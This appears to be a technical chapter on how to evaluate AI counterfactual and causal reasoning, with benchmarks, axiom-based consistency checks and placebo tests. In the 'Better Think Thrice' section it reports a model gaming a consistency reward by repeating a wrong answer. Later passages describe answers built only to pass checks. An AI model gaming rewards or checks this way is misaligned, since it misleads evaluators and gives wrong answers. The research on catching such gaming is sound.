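Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, build their worlds from short Python functions. Each function has a visible input x and at least one hidden number, r. The AI reads the code and sees one input with its output. It then has to say what the output could have been for a different input, had r stayed the same. One of their functions follows these rules:

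- If x is below 3 or at least 9, add x and r.
- If x is from 3 to 8 and r is at least 4, multiply x by 8 and then by r.
- If x is from 3 to 8 and r is below 4, add x and r.
- In every case, multiply the result by 7, subtract r, divide by 18 and return the remainder.

Suppose the function received x = 10 and returned 4, and the AI has to say what it would have returned for x = 5. The first rule applied, so the function returned the remainder after dividing 7(10 + r) − r, or 70 + 6r, by 18. The remainder is 4 if r is 1, 4 or 7, because 76, 94 and 112 are each 4 more than a multiple of 18. With x = 5, the function would have returned 5 if r is 1, 0 if r is 4, and 9 if r is 7. Larger values of r that fit the observation, such as 10 and 13, also give 0 or 9. The correct answer is therefore the set 0, 5 and 9.

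Vashishtha and colleagues put the division into their training functions on purpose, because in real life too, several hidden states can often explain the same observation. They score answers in two ways. Exact match requires the whole set and nothing else. The F1 score gives partial credit:

F1 = 2 × (correct values given) / (values given + values in the correct set)

An AI that answers only "0" scores 2 × 1/(1 + 3), or 0.5. One that lists all 18 possible remainders scores 2 × 3/(18 + 3), or 0.29, so listing them all doesn't help.

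The set plays the same role as the intervals in the section on limits, but the author of an invented world also knows how likely each hidden value was, so she could work out the probability of each answer. If she drew r uniformly from 1 to 12, four values fit the observation (1, 4, 7 and 10), and two of them lead to 0. The best answer would then give 0 a probability of one half, and 5 and 9 a probability of one quarter each. Neither score requires an answer to include these probabilities.

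### Showing and concealing the hidden number

Every question also has an easier version that states the value of r, so the AI can skip the abduction step and just run the code with the new input. Vashishtha and colleagues report that concealing r lowered the accuracy of strong 2025 models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, by 25 to 40%. With r concealed, o4-mini gave exactly the right set for 90% of long branching programs, 74% of programs with "while" loops, and 42% of programs with three hidden numbers. Several newer models have since succeeded these, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

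The drop also overstates how much trouble the models had with abduction itself. When r is hidden, a model has to work through several possible values and list every result, and a single arithmetic error makes the answer fail an exact match. To separate the two kinds of error, the team had o4-mini rate written solutions for planning and for execution. Larger Qwen models generally calculated more accurately than smaller ones but did not plan better. However, the team told o4-mini to give low planning marks for simply trying out values of r. Trying each value and keeping those that fit is a sound way to infer r when it has only a few possible values.

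The team also wrote word problems with a hidden amount. In one, Ravi orders 6 catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the food and an unstated service fee per tray. The total is $353.88, and the AI has to say what 11 trays would have cost. The fee is $0.50 per tray, so the answer is $648.78. Hiding such amounts lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 93% to 69%, and that of Meta's Llama 3.3 from 95% to 82%.

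However, an AI can solve the Ravi problem without working out the fee. Every part of the bill is proportional to the number of trays, so dividing $353.88 by 6 and multiplying by 11 gives the right answer. If the fee were a flat $3 for the whole order, the bill for 6 trays would be the same, but the correct answer for 11 would be $646.28 and this shortcut would fail. The team uses flat fees in some problems. It also checks that changing the hidden amount changes the answer, but the Ravi problem passes that check despite the shortcut. An evaluator who wants to test abduction should therefore also check whether each problem can be solved without inferring the hidden amount.

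### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Vashishtha and colleagues next trained three small Qwen models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on branching programs only. They compared imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce solutions written by a stronger model, with reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own solutions and earns a reward when the set is exactly right. The table gives exact-match scores for the 7-billion-parameter model.

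| Test programs | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Longer, with more nested branches | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Three hidden numbers | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| "While" loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

They conclude that imitation fails to carry over to new program structures and that reinforcement learning succeeds, but the scores support only a weaker version of this. Imitation improved all three models on programs with three hidden numbers, though less than reinforcement learning did, and made the two larger models slightly worse on loops. Reinforcement learning improved every model on every kind of program, but even the best model failed about nine in ten loop programs. According to o4-mini's ratings, the models trained with reinforcement learning usually had the right plan for unfamiliar programs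 but made mistakes carrying it out.

The two methods differ more clearly on the word problems. Neither method used word problems in training, yet reinforcement learning improved all three models on them, while imitation consistently failed to help. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning taught the models something more general than the layout of the training programs. It is weaker evidence against imitation in general, because the team used only one teacher, which got just 48% of the programs with three hidden numbers exactly right.

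### Rewarding pairs of answers

An AI can answer many counterfactual questions correctly and still misjudge what caused what. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a puzzle about a party. Anna is happy if she gets at least 4 candies, and Bill if he gets at least 6. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill both are, or if he gets at least 10 himself. Suppose Anna gets 3, Bill 7 and Dave 5. Dave is unhappy, but he would have been happy if Anna had been happy despite getting only 3. An AI has to get both the actual and the counterfactual outcome right to see that Anna's mood made the difference.

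Suppose an AI answers 20% of the questions about what happened and 20% of the counterfactual questions incorrectly. It gets both answers right for 80% of the parties if the two kinds of mistake always concern the same parties, but for only 60% if they never do. Its average error rate is the same in both cases. Hüyük and colleagues therefore ask both questions in one conversation and train the model to prefer pairs of answers that lead to the right conclusion about the cause. On the party puzzle, this reduced the errors of Microsoft's small Phi-3 mini model on both kinds of question and made its conclusions about causes more accurate.

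The puzzle states how many candies everyone gets, so the solver has no hidden facts to infer. By the standard of Vashishtha and colleagues, its counterfactual questions are really about interventions.

Hüyük and colleagues also trained models on three problems they call real-world: choosing a treatment for breast cancer, diagnosing faults in power lines, and solving a school mathematics problem. But the reference answers come from causal models that the team wrote, with the medical one based on a treatment guideline and published statistics. On the causal relation used in training, the best method cut the average error rate to 42% of the untrained model's. When models trained on how A affects B and how B affects C were tested on how A affects C, the error rate was between 58% and 69% of the untrained model's.

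When the test concerned a different effect of the same cause, the average error rate rose by 17% after training on written answers and roughly doubled after training on pairs. So a model can fail to apply what it has learned even to a closely related question about the same invented world.

### Learning to carry the noise over

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, removed language altogether to study how a network might perform abduction. They trained small networks from scratch, including a transformer, on sequences of number pairs that follow y = bx + u. The slope b stays the same within a sequence, while the noise u differs from pair to pair. After a number of pairs, the sequence points back to one of them and gives a new x. The network has to predict the y that this pair would have had. If b is 2 and the pair is (3, 7), then u is 1, and x = 5 would have given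 11. In general:

new y = old y + b × (new x − old x)

The network can therefore succeed by estimating b from all the pairs and copying one old y. The transformer became nearly perfect when given enough pairs. When Miller and colleagues removed its attention layers, the part that can copy earlier items, extra pairs no longer helped. Training on more varied sequences reduced the error, even on test sequences drawn from a different distribution. In a harder version, the networks saw one history of predator and prey populations and had to continue another that began with different populations but had the same random disturbances. The networks learned this too, and an older recurrent design did at least as well as the transformer.

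These experiments show that ordinary training can produce abduction when the training worlds require it. The network carries u over unchanged because that was correct in every sequence it trained on. If Miller and colleagues had generated worlds like the mirror model of the previous section, in which slow patients become fast under treatment, the network would have learned to reverse the noise. Data from a real patient's hospital could not show which of the two networks to trust, however many pairs it included.

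### Estimating effects from a table

Other researchers train networks to estimate the effects of actions from tables of data, such as hospital records. They use prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers trained on very large numbers of artificial tables. The user gives the trained network a whole table and a question about a new case, and the network answers without further training.

*Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) applies this to interventions. A program draws a structural causal model at random and uses it to generate a table in which the units' circumstances influence who gets the treatment. It then sets the treatment directly for new units from the same model and records the outcomes. The network is given the table and the new units' characteristics and treatments, and learns to predict their outcomes. Training repeats this with millions of causal models, so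 the network learns to estimate effects without being given the causal structure.

On tables from six kinds of invented world, the network did about as well as methods that knew the true causal diagram. In one kind, a hidden cause influences both the treatment and the outcome, so the table isn't enough to determine the effect, and the network gave suitably wide ranges. But when the data fit several answers, the network's range reflects how often its training program generated each kind of world.

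Robertson and colleagues also used two tables of real data, one on smartphone sales and the other on law students. Nobody knows the true effects in either, so they fitted equations to a widely accepted causal diagram and simulated the reference outcomes. The network came closer to these outcomes than the methods that were not given the diagram. This shows that its answers largely match those of the accepted model, but that model could be wrong.

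CausalPFN, a similar network, assumes that the table records every characteristic that influences both treatment and outcome. Mourao, Hajage and colleagues tested it in worlds where this is true (*Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, 2026). They generated 1,000 artificial tables from the frequencies of treatments and outcomes in real patient data, so they could calculate the true average effect. In one scenario, the treatment lowers the risk of pancreatitis by 6.2 percentage points. The table shows some results for samples of 200 patients.

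| Method | Average error | 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing treated and untreated patients directly | 5.9 points | 76.8% |
| Weighting patients, with a logistic regression | 0.5 points | 94.9% |
| Weighting patients, with the network TabPFN | 0.4 points | 94.3% |
| CausalPFN | 3.0 points | 76.3% |

CausalPFN removed about half of the error in the direct comparison, but its intervals contained the truth no more often, partly because they were too narrow. The patients in this scenario came from a randomized trial of a different treatment. Mourao and colleagues studied the effect of a surgical cut made during the procedure, and the trial did not randomize which patients received the cut. The trial therefore supplied realistic patients but not the reference answer.

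TabPFN did much better in the same test, although it was trained only for prediction. Here it only estimated each patient's chance of getting the treatment, and a standard formula handled the rest of the calculation. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) reports similar success with "doubly robust" methods, which combine a model of who gets treated with a model of outcomes. In complex artificial settings, TabPFN and a similar network beat all the conventional models when used in these methods, and their intervals approached the intended coverage as the samples grew. But TabPFN can also fail within a standard method. When Mourao and colleagues used it to predict outcomes with and without the treatment, its intervals contained the truth only 83.9% of the time.

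### How the generator can decide which method wins

Gentzel and colleagues (2019) and Curth and colleagues (2021) criticised tests of this kind because the design of the generator can determine which method scores best. The same problem affects semi-synthetic tests, which use real people's characteristics but simulate some or all of the outcomes.

*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) compares two networks, CausalPFN and Do-PFN, in different kinds of artificial worlds. In its "back-door" worlds, the data include everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and CausalPFN's error is 0.21, compared with 0.36 for Do-PFN. In its "front-door" worlds, a hidden factor influences both, but the treatment affects the outcome entirely through a recorded intermediate step. CausalPFN's error there is 0.49, while Do-PFN's is almost unchanged at 0.37. If only one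 of these tests were published, the network that looked better would depend on which test it was.

Less visible design choices also affect test results. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) uses the RealCause benchmark, which simulates outcomes from recorded characteristics alone. This rules out hidden confounding, so ignoring that possibility doesn't lower a method's score.

RealCause also generates a unit's two potential outcomes independently, as Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*. In the invented worlds from the Do-PFN paper, by contrast, the two outcomes are almost perfectly correlated wherever anyone can compute the correlation. If σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the outcomes with and without the action, and ρ is the correlation between them, the effect varies between units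 with variance

σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

Suppose a treatment shortens an illness by 3 days on average, and recovery times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 days with or without treatment. If each patient's recovery times with and without treatment are independent, the standard deviation of the effect is √32, or about 5.7 days, and the treatment prolongs the illness of about 30% of patients. If the two times have a correlation of 0.8, that share falls to about 12%, and at a correlation of 1 it is zero. A trial would give the same results in all three cases. An AI that reports 30% would therefore look accurate on a benchmark like RealCause and badly wrong on one where the two times are strongly correlated, and neither result would show what happens to real patients.

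Do-PFN and CausalPFN are trained on only one of each unit's two potential outcomes, although their generators could supply both, and their estimates of individual effects treat the two outcomes as independent. Danisman and colleagues retrained both models on the two outcomes together. In the Do-PFN worlds, the retrained Do-PFN gave better ranges for individual effects than the original, even when they gave the original the correct correlation between the outcomes. Retraining also improved Do-PFN's estimates of average effects on RealCause, where the outcomes are independent. CausalPFN improved less, and its ranges in the Do-PFN worlds improved only when the original and retrained versions gave equally fine-grained predictions.

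Do-PFN gained in both kinds of world, which begins to answer the critics. An evaluator can see whether a method's advantage depends on a disputed feature by varying that feature instead of fixing it, though she can only vary features she has thought of. Danisman and colleagues recommend varying the correlation between outcomes, and evaluators could do the same with hidden confounding.

Another reply is to check the generator against real data. *Use What You Know* (2026) trained a network on tables from its random causal models and measured how well the network predicted outcomes in 13 real datasets. Good predictions would show that the artificial tables resemble real ones, but not that the artificial effects resemble real effects, because generators with different effects can produce identical tables. Li and Ji's simulated survey participants had the same weakness.

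The strongest reply is that a method can fail even in an invented world that satisfies all its assumptions, as CausalPFN's intervals did. An evaluator can learn from such a failure without believing the invented world is realistic. She learns less from a success, because the real world may violate an assumption that held in the invented one.

### Transfer to new programs, word problems and real events

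Vashishtha and colleagues showed transfer to new programs, though scores on loops were very low. They also showed transfer from code to word problems, at least for small models trained by reinforcement learning. The new programs and the word problems are still invented worlds with exact rules. The AI can read those rules in the code or the story, whereas a doctor has no list of rules that determine how long her patient will be ill. Neither Vashishtha and colleagues nor Hüyük and colleagues tested their trained models on real events.

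Robertson and colleagues are optimistic about networks trained on artificial tables, because TabPFN predicts well on real data after training only on artificial ones. They also say that Do-PFN's performance depends critically on whether its artificial worlds capture real causal complexity. TabPFN predicts outcomes that eventually appear in the data, so its developers can find where the artificial tables led to wrong predictions and improve the tables, which they couldn't do if nobody observed the outcomes.

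Danisman and colleagues came closer to a real counterfactual by using data on twins. They treated one twin's outcome as what would have happened to the other had their birth weights been exchanged. After retraining on both outcomes together, the networks predicted the second twin's outcome with 22 to 48% less squared error than the original networks. The original networks had to assume a correlation between the twins, and this comparison averages their error over random guesses at that correlation within the range the data allow. When the guesses were mostly near the reported correlation of 0.5 to 0.7, the original networks did about as well as the retrained ones. The twins are real people who played no part in the artificial training, so this is evidence of transfer. But a twin is a different person, so the result supports a claim about how similar twins are more than a claim about what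 a different birth weight would have done to either of them.

Real software would allow a stricter test, because an evaluator can restore a saved state and run the action that wasn't taken. The evaluator could train one of two identical models on generated functions, then ask both about changes to real programs whose settings they can't see. If the trained model did better, its skill would have carried over to individual real cases.

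For people, she could compare the two models' forecasts of randomized trials, though an improvement there would show transfer only to average effects.

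## Checking answers against each other with the logic of counterfactuals

An evaluator who has no reference answer can still catch some mistakes by asking an AI several related questions and checking whether its answers could all be true. Suppose an AI says in one conversation that steroids would have saved a patient, and in another that the patient would have died even with them. At least one answer is wrong, but the evaluator can't tell which. Answers that are consistent with each other may also all be wrong.

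### Effectiveness, composition and reversibility

In 1998, David Galles and Judea Pearl proposed three axioms for counterfactual statements about causal models. Here, [X = x] Y = y means "if someone had set X to x, Y would have been y".

Effectiveness means that the premise holds in the imagined situation:

[X = x] X = x

Ana drove to work, and an AI is asked whether she would have been late if she had taken the bus, and how she would have got there. If it answers "late, because she couldn't have found a parking space", it is assuming that she drove, which contradicts the question's premise that she took the bus.

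Composition means that adding something that would have happened anyway makes no difference:

if [X = x] W = w and [X = x] Y = y, then [X = x, W = w] Y = y

Suppose the AI says that if Ana had taken the bus, she would have left at eight and been late. If the evaluator asks whether she would have been late had she taken the bus and left at eight, the AI must answer yes. When a premise is actually true, the answer must match what happened. The patient in our first example died without steroids, so the AI must say that she would have died if doctors had withheld them. An AI that gives her a 40% chance of surviving without steroids has quoted an average for similar patients and ignored her record.

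Reversibility is less intuitive:

if [X = x, W = w] Y = y and [X = x, Y = y] W = w, then [X = x] Y = y

The reversibility axiom covers only models whose equations have a single solution. In an example without X, W is whether Tom went to a party and Y is whether Ana did. If Ana would have gone if Tom had, and Tom would have gone if Ana had, reversibility implies that both went. But each might have promised to go if the other did, and both might have stayed at home. The two promises form a feedback loop with two stable outcomes, so the axiom doesn't apply. Dating the decisions usually removes the loop. If Tom had to decide on Monday and Ana on Tuesday, her decision could depend on his, but not the reverse.

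### Soundness and completeness

Galles and Pearl proved that the axioms are sound, meaning they hold in every causal model of this kind. If an AI's answers violate an axiom, no such model fits all the answers.

An axiom system is complete if every statement that holds in all the models follows from the axioms. Galles and Pearl proved their axioms complete for models in which the variables have a fixed causal order. In *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern extended the result to all models with unique solutions, and to statements that contain "and", "or" and "not". His system includes ordinary logic and two further axioms that together mean each variable would have had exactly one value. It also has an axiom for models without feedback, which states that if each variable in a chain affects the next, the last can't affect the first.

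Because the axioms are complete, if no contradiction follows from them and the AI's answers, then some causal model makes all the answers true, though that model need not describe the actual world. A few spot checks establish less, because a contradiction may follow only from several answers taken together.

### Which checks depend on a theory

Philosophers developed logics of counterfactuals before causal models existed. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis held that "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B happens in the possible worlds closest to ours in which A happens. Stalnaker assumed there is always a single closest world, while Lewis allowed ties.

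*From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern, 2018) relates these logics to causal models. In one example, a forest fire follows both a lightning strike and a dropped match. The closest world without the match still has a fire if either cause was enough alone, but not if the fire needed both. The equations of a causal model thus determine which worlds count as close, and Halpern proves that any model without feedback has an arrangement of worlds that gives the same answers.

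But many arrangements of worlds match no causal model. Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories both allow a world where Tom and Ana both go to the party to be closer to ours than any world where only one of them goes. Then each would have gone if the other had, even though neither went, which violates reversibility. The table compares six checks.

| Check | Causal models without feedback | Stalnaker | Lewis |
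|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | holds | holds | holds |
| Composition | holds | holds | holds |
| No circle of three | holds | holds | holds |
| Conditional excluded middle | holds | holds | fails |
| Reversibility | holds | fails | fails |
| Merging two "ifs" | holds | fails | fails |

The circle of three is Halpern's example, set here at a party. Suppose an AI says that if Ana had gone, Tom would have gone but not Eve; if Tom had gone, Eve would have but not Ana; and if Eve had gone, Ana would have but not Tom. At least one of them goes in a closest world where anyone in the trio goes. If Ana goes in that world, it is also a closest world in which Ana goes, so Tom goes and Eve doesn't. But then it is also a closest world in which Tom goes, so Eve does go, a contradiction. The same happens if we start with Tom or Eve. Halpern found equations with feedback that make all three answers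 true, but he knows of no interesting real situation that such equations describe, so an evaluator can use this check with little risk of rejecting true answers.

Merging two "ifs" means treating "if she had taken the drug, then if she had also rested, she would have recovered" as equivalent to "if she had taken the drug and rested, she would have recovered". Barbero and Sandu (2018), in *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence*, prove that this is valid in causal models without feedback when the two premises concern different variables. It can fail in the possible-worlds theories, because the second "if" starts a new search for the closest world, which may be one where she rested but didn't take the drug.

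Lewis and Stalnaker disagree mainly about conditional excluded middle. Suppose nobody tossed a coin. Stalnaker assumes there is a single closest world in which someone tosses it, so either "it would have landed heads" or "it would have landed tails" is true. Lewis allows worlds with heads and worlds with tails to be equally close, in which case both statements are false. An AI that denies both therefore makes a mistake under Stalnaker's theory but not under Lewis's. A defender of Stalnaker could add that one of the statements may be true even though nothing settles which, so an AI can decline to choose between them without making a mistake.

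Stalnaker's view holds in causal models for a single case, because the equations and background factors determine one outcome. Barbero and Sandu show that it can fail for statements about a set of cases. If some patients on a ward would have recovered with a drug and others would not, an AI can correctly deny both that the patients would have recovered and that they would not have.

The disagreement also affects probabilities. Suppose an AI gives a 50% probability to "she would have lived" and 30% to "she would have died". The missing 20% is an error under Stalnaker's theory, but under Lewis's it can be the probability that both statements are false. A total above 100% is an error under either theory. The evaluator can avoid the issue by asking for the patient's chance of living and her chance of dying had she received the drug, since these must add up to 100% under both theories.

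### Probabilities that don't add up

Suppose an AI says that a treatment raises the success rate by 20 points, helps 30% of patients and hurts 5%. As in the 60/40 trial, the share helped minus the share hurt must equal the average effect, but 30 − 5 is 25, so at least one figure is wrong. The conflict would disappear if the share hurt were 10%, the share helped were 25% or the effect were 25 points. The evaluator can find this error without any data, but she would need data from a trial to check the answers against bounds.

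She can also compare the AI's claims about a population with what it tells individual patients. Suppose the AI corrects the share of people the treatment hurts to 10%, keeps the share it helps at 30%, and adds that 60% of patients succeed with the treatment. Among patients who receive the treatment at random and recover, the treatment must then have made the difference for 30 out of 60, or half. If the AI gives these patients an average probability of 80% that the treatment made the difference, it implies that the treatment helps 0.8 × 60%, or 48%, of the population, which contradicts its earlier figure of 30%.

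To score such conflicts, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treat probabilities as prices for bets. If an AI prices "she would have lived" at 50 cents and "she would have died" at 60 cents, anyone who sells it both bets for $1.10 will pay out only $1. The score is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee under a standard market rule, whatever the outcome. If p is the probability of a statement and q the probability of its negation, the score is

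V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This score is zero when p + q = 1. For probabilities of 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also add up to 10 points away from 100%, but their score is about 0.057 because the market rule penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

We can extend the calculation to the treatment even though bets on whether a patient is helped or hurt could never pay out, because it only requires a profit whichever of the four response types the patient belongs to. If the AI's answers are that 60% of patients succeed with the treatment, 40% succeed without it, 30% are helped and 5% are hurt, the score is only about 0.0017, so this clear contradiction would pass.

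A tolerant threshold makes sense when the answers come from separate conversations, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If the effect, the share helped and the share hurt each vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the gap between the stated effect and the share helped minus the share hurt has a standard deviation of about 5 points. A 5-point gap in one set of answers could therefore easily be due to chance. Asking each question 25 times and averaging the answers reduces the gap's standard deviation to about 1 point. If all the figures appear in one reply, the evaluator can treat any gap larger than rounding as an error.

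Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models from 2024 on questions about real events whose outcomes the researchers knew. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Consistency on one check of conditional probabilities had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy, but other checks showed little correlation. The team then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it was adjusting for, but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Inconsistency may therefore help an evaluator judge a model, but a developer who trains it away can remove that evidence without improving the model. Nobody knows whether consistency goes with accuracy on counterfactual questions, except in systems where someone can replay the situation with the other action.

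### Testing image models without the true image

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, turned the axioms into tests for programs that edit pictures. In their simplest experiment, a program sees a coloured handwritten digit and has to draw what the same person would have written had the digit or the colour been different. Nobody has the true picture to compare, so they measured three other things:

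- For composition, they asked for no change and measured how much the picture changed anyway.
- For effectiveness, they asked for a different digit or colour and had separate programs identify the digit and colour in the result.
- For reversibility, they asked for a change, then asked the program to undo it, and compared the result with the original.

The table shows results for changes of digit. The differences are in average pixel intensity, so lower is better.

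| Program | Difference when asked for no change | Shows the requested digit | Difference after changing the digit and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the picture unchanged | 0 | 10.5% | 0 |
| Ignores the picture and draws a new one | 19.0 | 97.1% | 19.0 |
| Variational autoencoder | 6.0 | 98.7% | 7.7 |
| Generative adversarial network | 4.9 | 94.3% | 9.2 |

The programs in the top two rows are deliberately bad, and they show why a single test isn't enough. The one that returns the picture unchanged scores perfectly on composition and reversibility, and the one that ignores the picture gets nearly the best score on effectiveness. The autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a short code and redraws it from the code, is a worse compromise than it seems, because after ten requests for no change its picture differed from the original by 17.4, almost as much as an unrelated picture would.

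The tests also revealed a causal mistake. Monteiro and colleagues trained an autoencoder on pictures in which each digit nearly always had its own colour. When they asked it to change only the digit, it changed the colour too, because it had learned the correlation between them. Its colours were off by 10.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 for an autoencoder trained on pictures with random colours. The error fell to 2.3 points when they gave 1% of the training pictures random colours and then resampled the pictures to break the link between digit and colour.

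In photographs of faces, better results on one test came with worse results on the other. When a larger autoencoder kept all the details it had inferred from a photograph, the picture changed by only 3.7 when nobody had asked for a change, but the autoencoder was worse at adding or removing a smile. When it kept only some of the details, it was better at smiles, but the unrequested change rose to 20.9. The axioms don't determine how an evaluator should weigh one test against the other.

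Effectiveness also depends on the program that identifies the digit. When Monteiro and colleagues trained this program on pictures in which digit and colour were linked, its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 90.7%, but their ranking of the image models hardly changed.

Undoing a change is a fair test only if the outcome completely reveals the background factors, which Monteiro and colleagues assume for their demonstration. Otherwise, even a flawless reasoner could fail it. For example, the function with a hidden number r in the previous section returned 4 for x = 10, and if r was 4, it would have returned 0 for x = 5. But someone who sees only the 0 can't get back to 4 with certainty, because r could also be 6 or 8, and the function would then have returned 16 or 10 for x = 10.

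A program can also pass all three tests and draw the wrong pictures. Suppose it reverses the slant of the handwriting whenever it turns a 3 into a 7, and reverses it again on the way back. It still passes, because it leaves the picture alone when asked for no change, draws a clear 7 in the right colour, and restores the original exactly. But if the writer's slant would have stayed the same, every 7 is wrong. Monteiro and colleagues looked at some pictures and found that slant and thickness seemed to stay the same, but they judged this from their knowledge of handwriting, not from the three axioms.

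### Changing a premise and changing it back

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, apply a similar idea to language models under the name double counterfactual consistency. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It changes something in the question and answers the changed version.
3. It makes another change, intended to restore the original question, and answers again.
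4. The score is 1 if the answers in steps 1 and 3 match, and 0 if they don't.

The model does the first three steps in a single reply, usually after seeing a few worked examples, and invents the changes itself. In one case, a shop sold 40 televisions, of which a quarter were smart TVs and an eighth were analogue, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had to say how many were OLED. It answered 25. It then supposed that the shop had sold 5 more smart TVs because of a promotion, with the total unchanged, and answered 20. Finally, it cancelled the promotion and answered 25 again, so it scored 1.

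Lin and colleagues take a matching pair as evidence that the model also got the middle answer right. But Phi-4's last calculation starts again from the 40 televisions and never uses the 20, so it would have received the same score if its middle answer had been 30. The patient from the section on causal models, who took 14 days to recover, would provide a stricter test. A model that no longer had her original record would have to use the 11 days with treatment to get back to the 14 days without it.

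The score can also be 0 when every answer is right. In another problem, Phi-4 worked out that a child's collection of 62 toys included 14 bouncy balls. It changed the total to 70 and correctly answered 22. When it tried to restore the original question, it changed the total back to 62 but mistakenly reduced the number of stuffed animals from 8 to 6. It correctly answered 16 for that new problem.

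Lin and colleagues tested six fairly small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-4, Phi-3.5 Mini, and the 8B and 4B versions of Qwen3. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most models were more often accurate than consistent. On CruxEval, which asks about short Python functions, they were generally more consistent than accurate. Both measures were low on harder mathematics problems. Lin and colleagues suggest that the models had memorized answers to GSM8K, which may be true, but errors like the one with the toys would also produce this pattern.

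They also used the score to improve answers, by having a model try again until the original and restored answers matched. This took about four attempts on average. The effect on accuracy depended on the problems:

| Problems | Effect of retrying until the answers match |
|---|---|
| GSM8K with an added "if" condition | Substantial improvement |
| GSM8K with irrelevant information added | Improvement, except for the Qwen models |
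| CruxEval with a counterfactual change | Better for the Llama models, worse for the others |
| Original GSM8K | Little or no improvement over worked examples alone |

The worked examples seemed to disrupt the Qwen models' usual way of reasoning. With instructions alone, Qwen improved on both altered versions of GSM8K.

Training a model with the score as a reward raised accuracy slightly more on the altered GSM8K problems. However, Lin and colleagues warn that a model that can see its original answer may learn to repeat it, and they found it essential to stop training early. To show this, they trained Llama 3.2 3B for longer. One problem says to give Randolph's age as 0 unless he is at least 63 years older than Sydney. He is 5 years older, so the correct answer is 0, but the model answered 55. In the last step, it reasoned that it should give a random number, then wrote 55 again and earned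 the full reward despite being wrong.

Running the three steps as separate conversations, each containing only the previous step's answer, would remove this direct shortcut but take more compute. A model could still choose changes that make no difference to the answer.

### Consistent answers that are false

If an AI contradicts itself, at least one of its answers is wrong, but consistent answers can also be wrong. The simplest way to be consistent is to say that the action never makes a difference. Such an AI says that the average effect is zero and that the treatment helps nobody and hurts nobody, so the share helped minus the share hurt equals the average effect (0 − 0 = 0). Its answers also imply that changing the treatment and then changing it back gives the original outcome, as consistency requires.

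The effectiveness check caught the program that returned pictures unchanged, because a picture of a 3 still shows a 3 when someone asks for a 7. A written answer can state the premise separately from the outcome, so an AI that always leaves the outcome unchanged can pass by saying, "She would have had steroids, and she would have died anyway." All its answers are true in a causal model where steroids do nothing. The axioms are sound, meaning they hold in every causal model, so no check based on them can catch this AI.

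A false theory can also be much more detailed. The parallel and mirror models of the infection can't both be true, but in both, adding the treatment and then removing it returns the patient to 14 days. An AI that answers from either model will never contradict itself, however many questions the evaluator asks.

An evaluator can expose some of these theories by adding answers that she has verified. A trial that finds a 20-point gain contradicts the AI that always answers "no difference". It can also reveal errors in answers that nobody can verify. If an AI says that a treatment helps 30% of patients and hurts 20%, which implies a 10-point gain, the trial shows that at least one of those shares is wrong. But the trial would not contradict an AI that says 30% and 10%, even if the true shares are 20% and 0%, because both pairs imply a 20-point gain. Verified answers expose a false theory only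 if it contradicts them, so an evaluator should look for questions on which the plausible theories disagree, such as recovery times by age in the infection example.

She should also keep the verified answers secret, because an AI that knows them can make exceptions for those cases and keep its theory for the rest. When a program can be replayed, she can pick cases at random and run the other action. If a theory is wrong about 10% of cases, the chance of finding no errors is about 12% with 20 random replays and about 1% with 44. With patients, she can add only averages, so a false theory that matches all of them will go undetected.

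## Placebo tests, negative controls and comparisons with trials

Suppose an 80-year-old woman caught a chest infection last winter, and her family asks an AI whether a vaccine would have prevented it. The AI analyses her clinic's records and finds that chest infections were 10 percentage points less common among vaccinated patients than among unvaccinated patients of the same age and sex, so it answers that the vaccine would probably have protected her. An evaluator can't observe the winter the woman would have had with the vaccine, but can test the estimate behind the answer by applying the AI's method to something the vaccine can't affect, where the correct result is zero.

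### When an action seems to change what it cannot change

Nobody assigned the vaccine at random. Frail people find it harder to get to the clinic and also catch more infections, so the vaccinated patients would probably have done better even if they had received a placebo. Frailty is a confounder, something that influences both who gets a treatment and how they fare. The AI adjusted for age and sex but couldn't adjust for frailty, because the clinic doesn't record it.

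The evaluator reruns the analysis with falls over the winter as the outcome. The vaccine can't prevent falls, but vaccinated patients were 7 percentage points more likely to avoid one. That difference is bias, so some of the 10-point difference in the original analysis is probably bias too.

It is tempting to subtract the 7 and report an effect of 3 points. Write τ for the vaccine's true effect on infections, b for the bias in the infection estimate and c for the bias in the falls estimate. Leaving chance aside:

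10 = τ + b
7 = 0 + c
10 − 7 = τ + (b − c)

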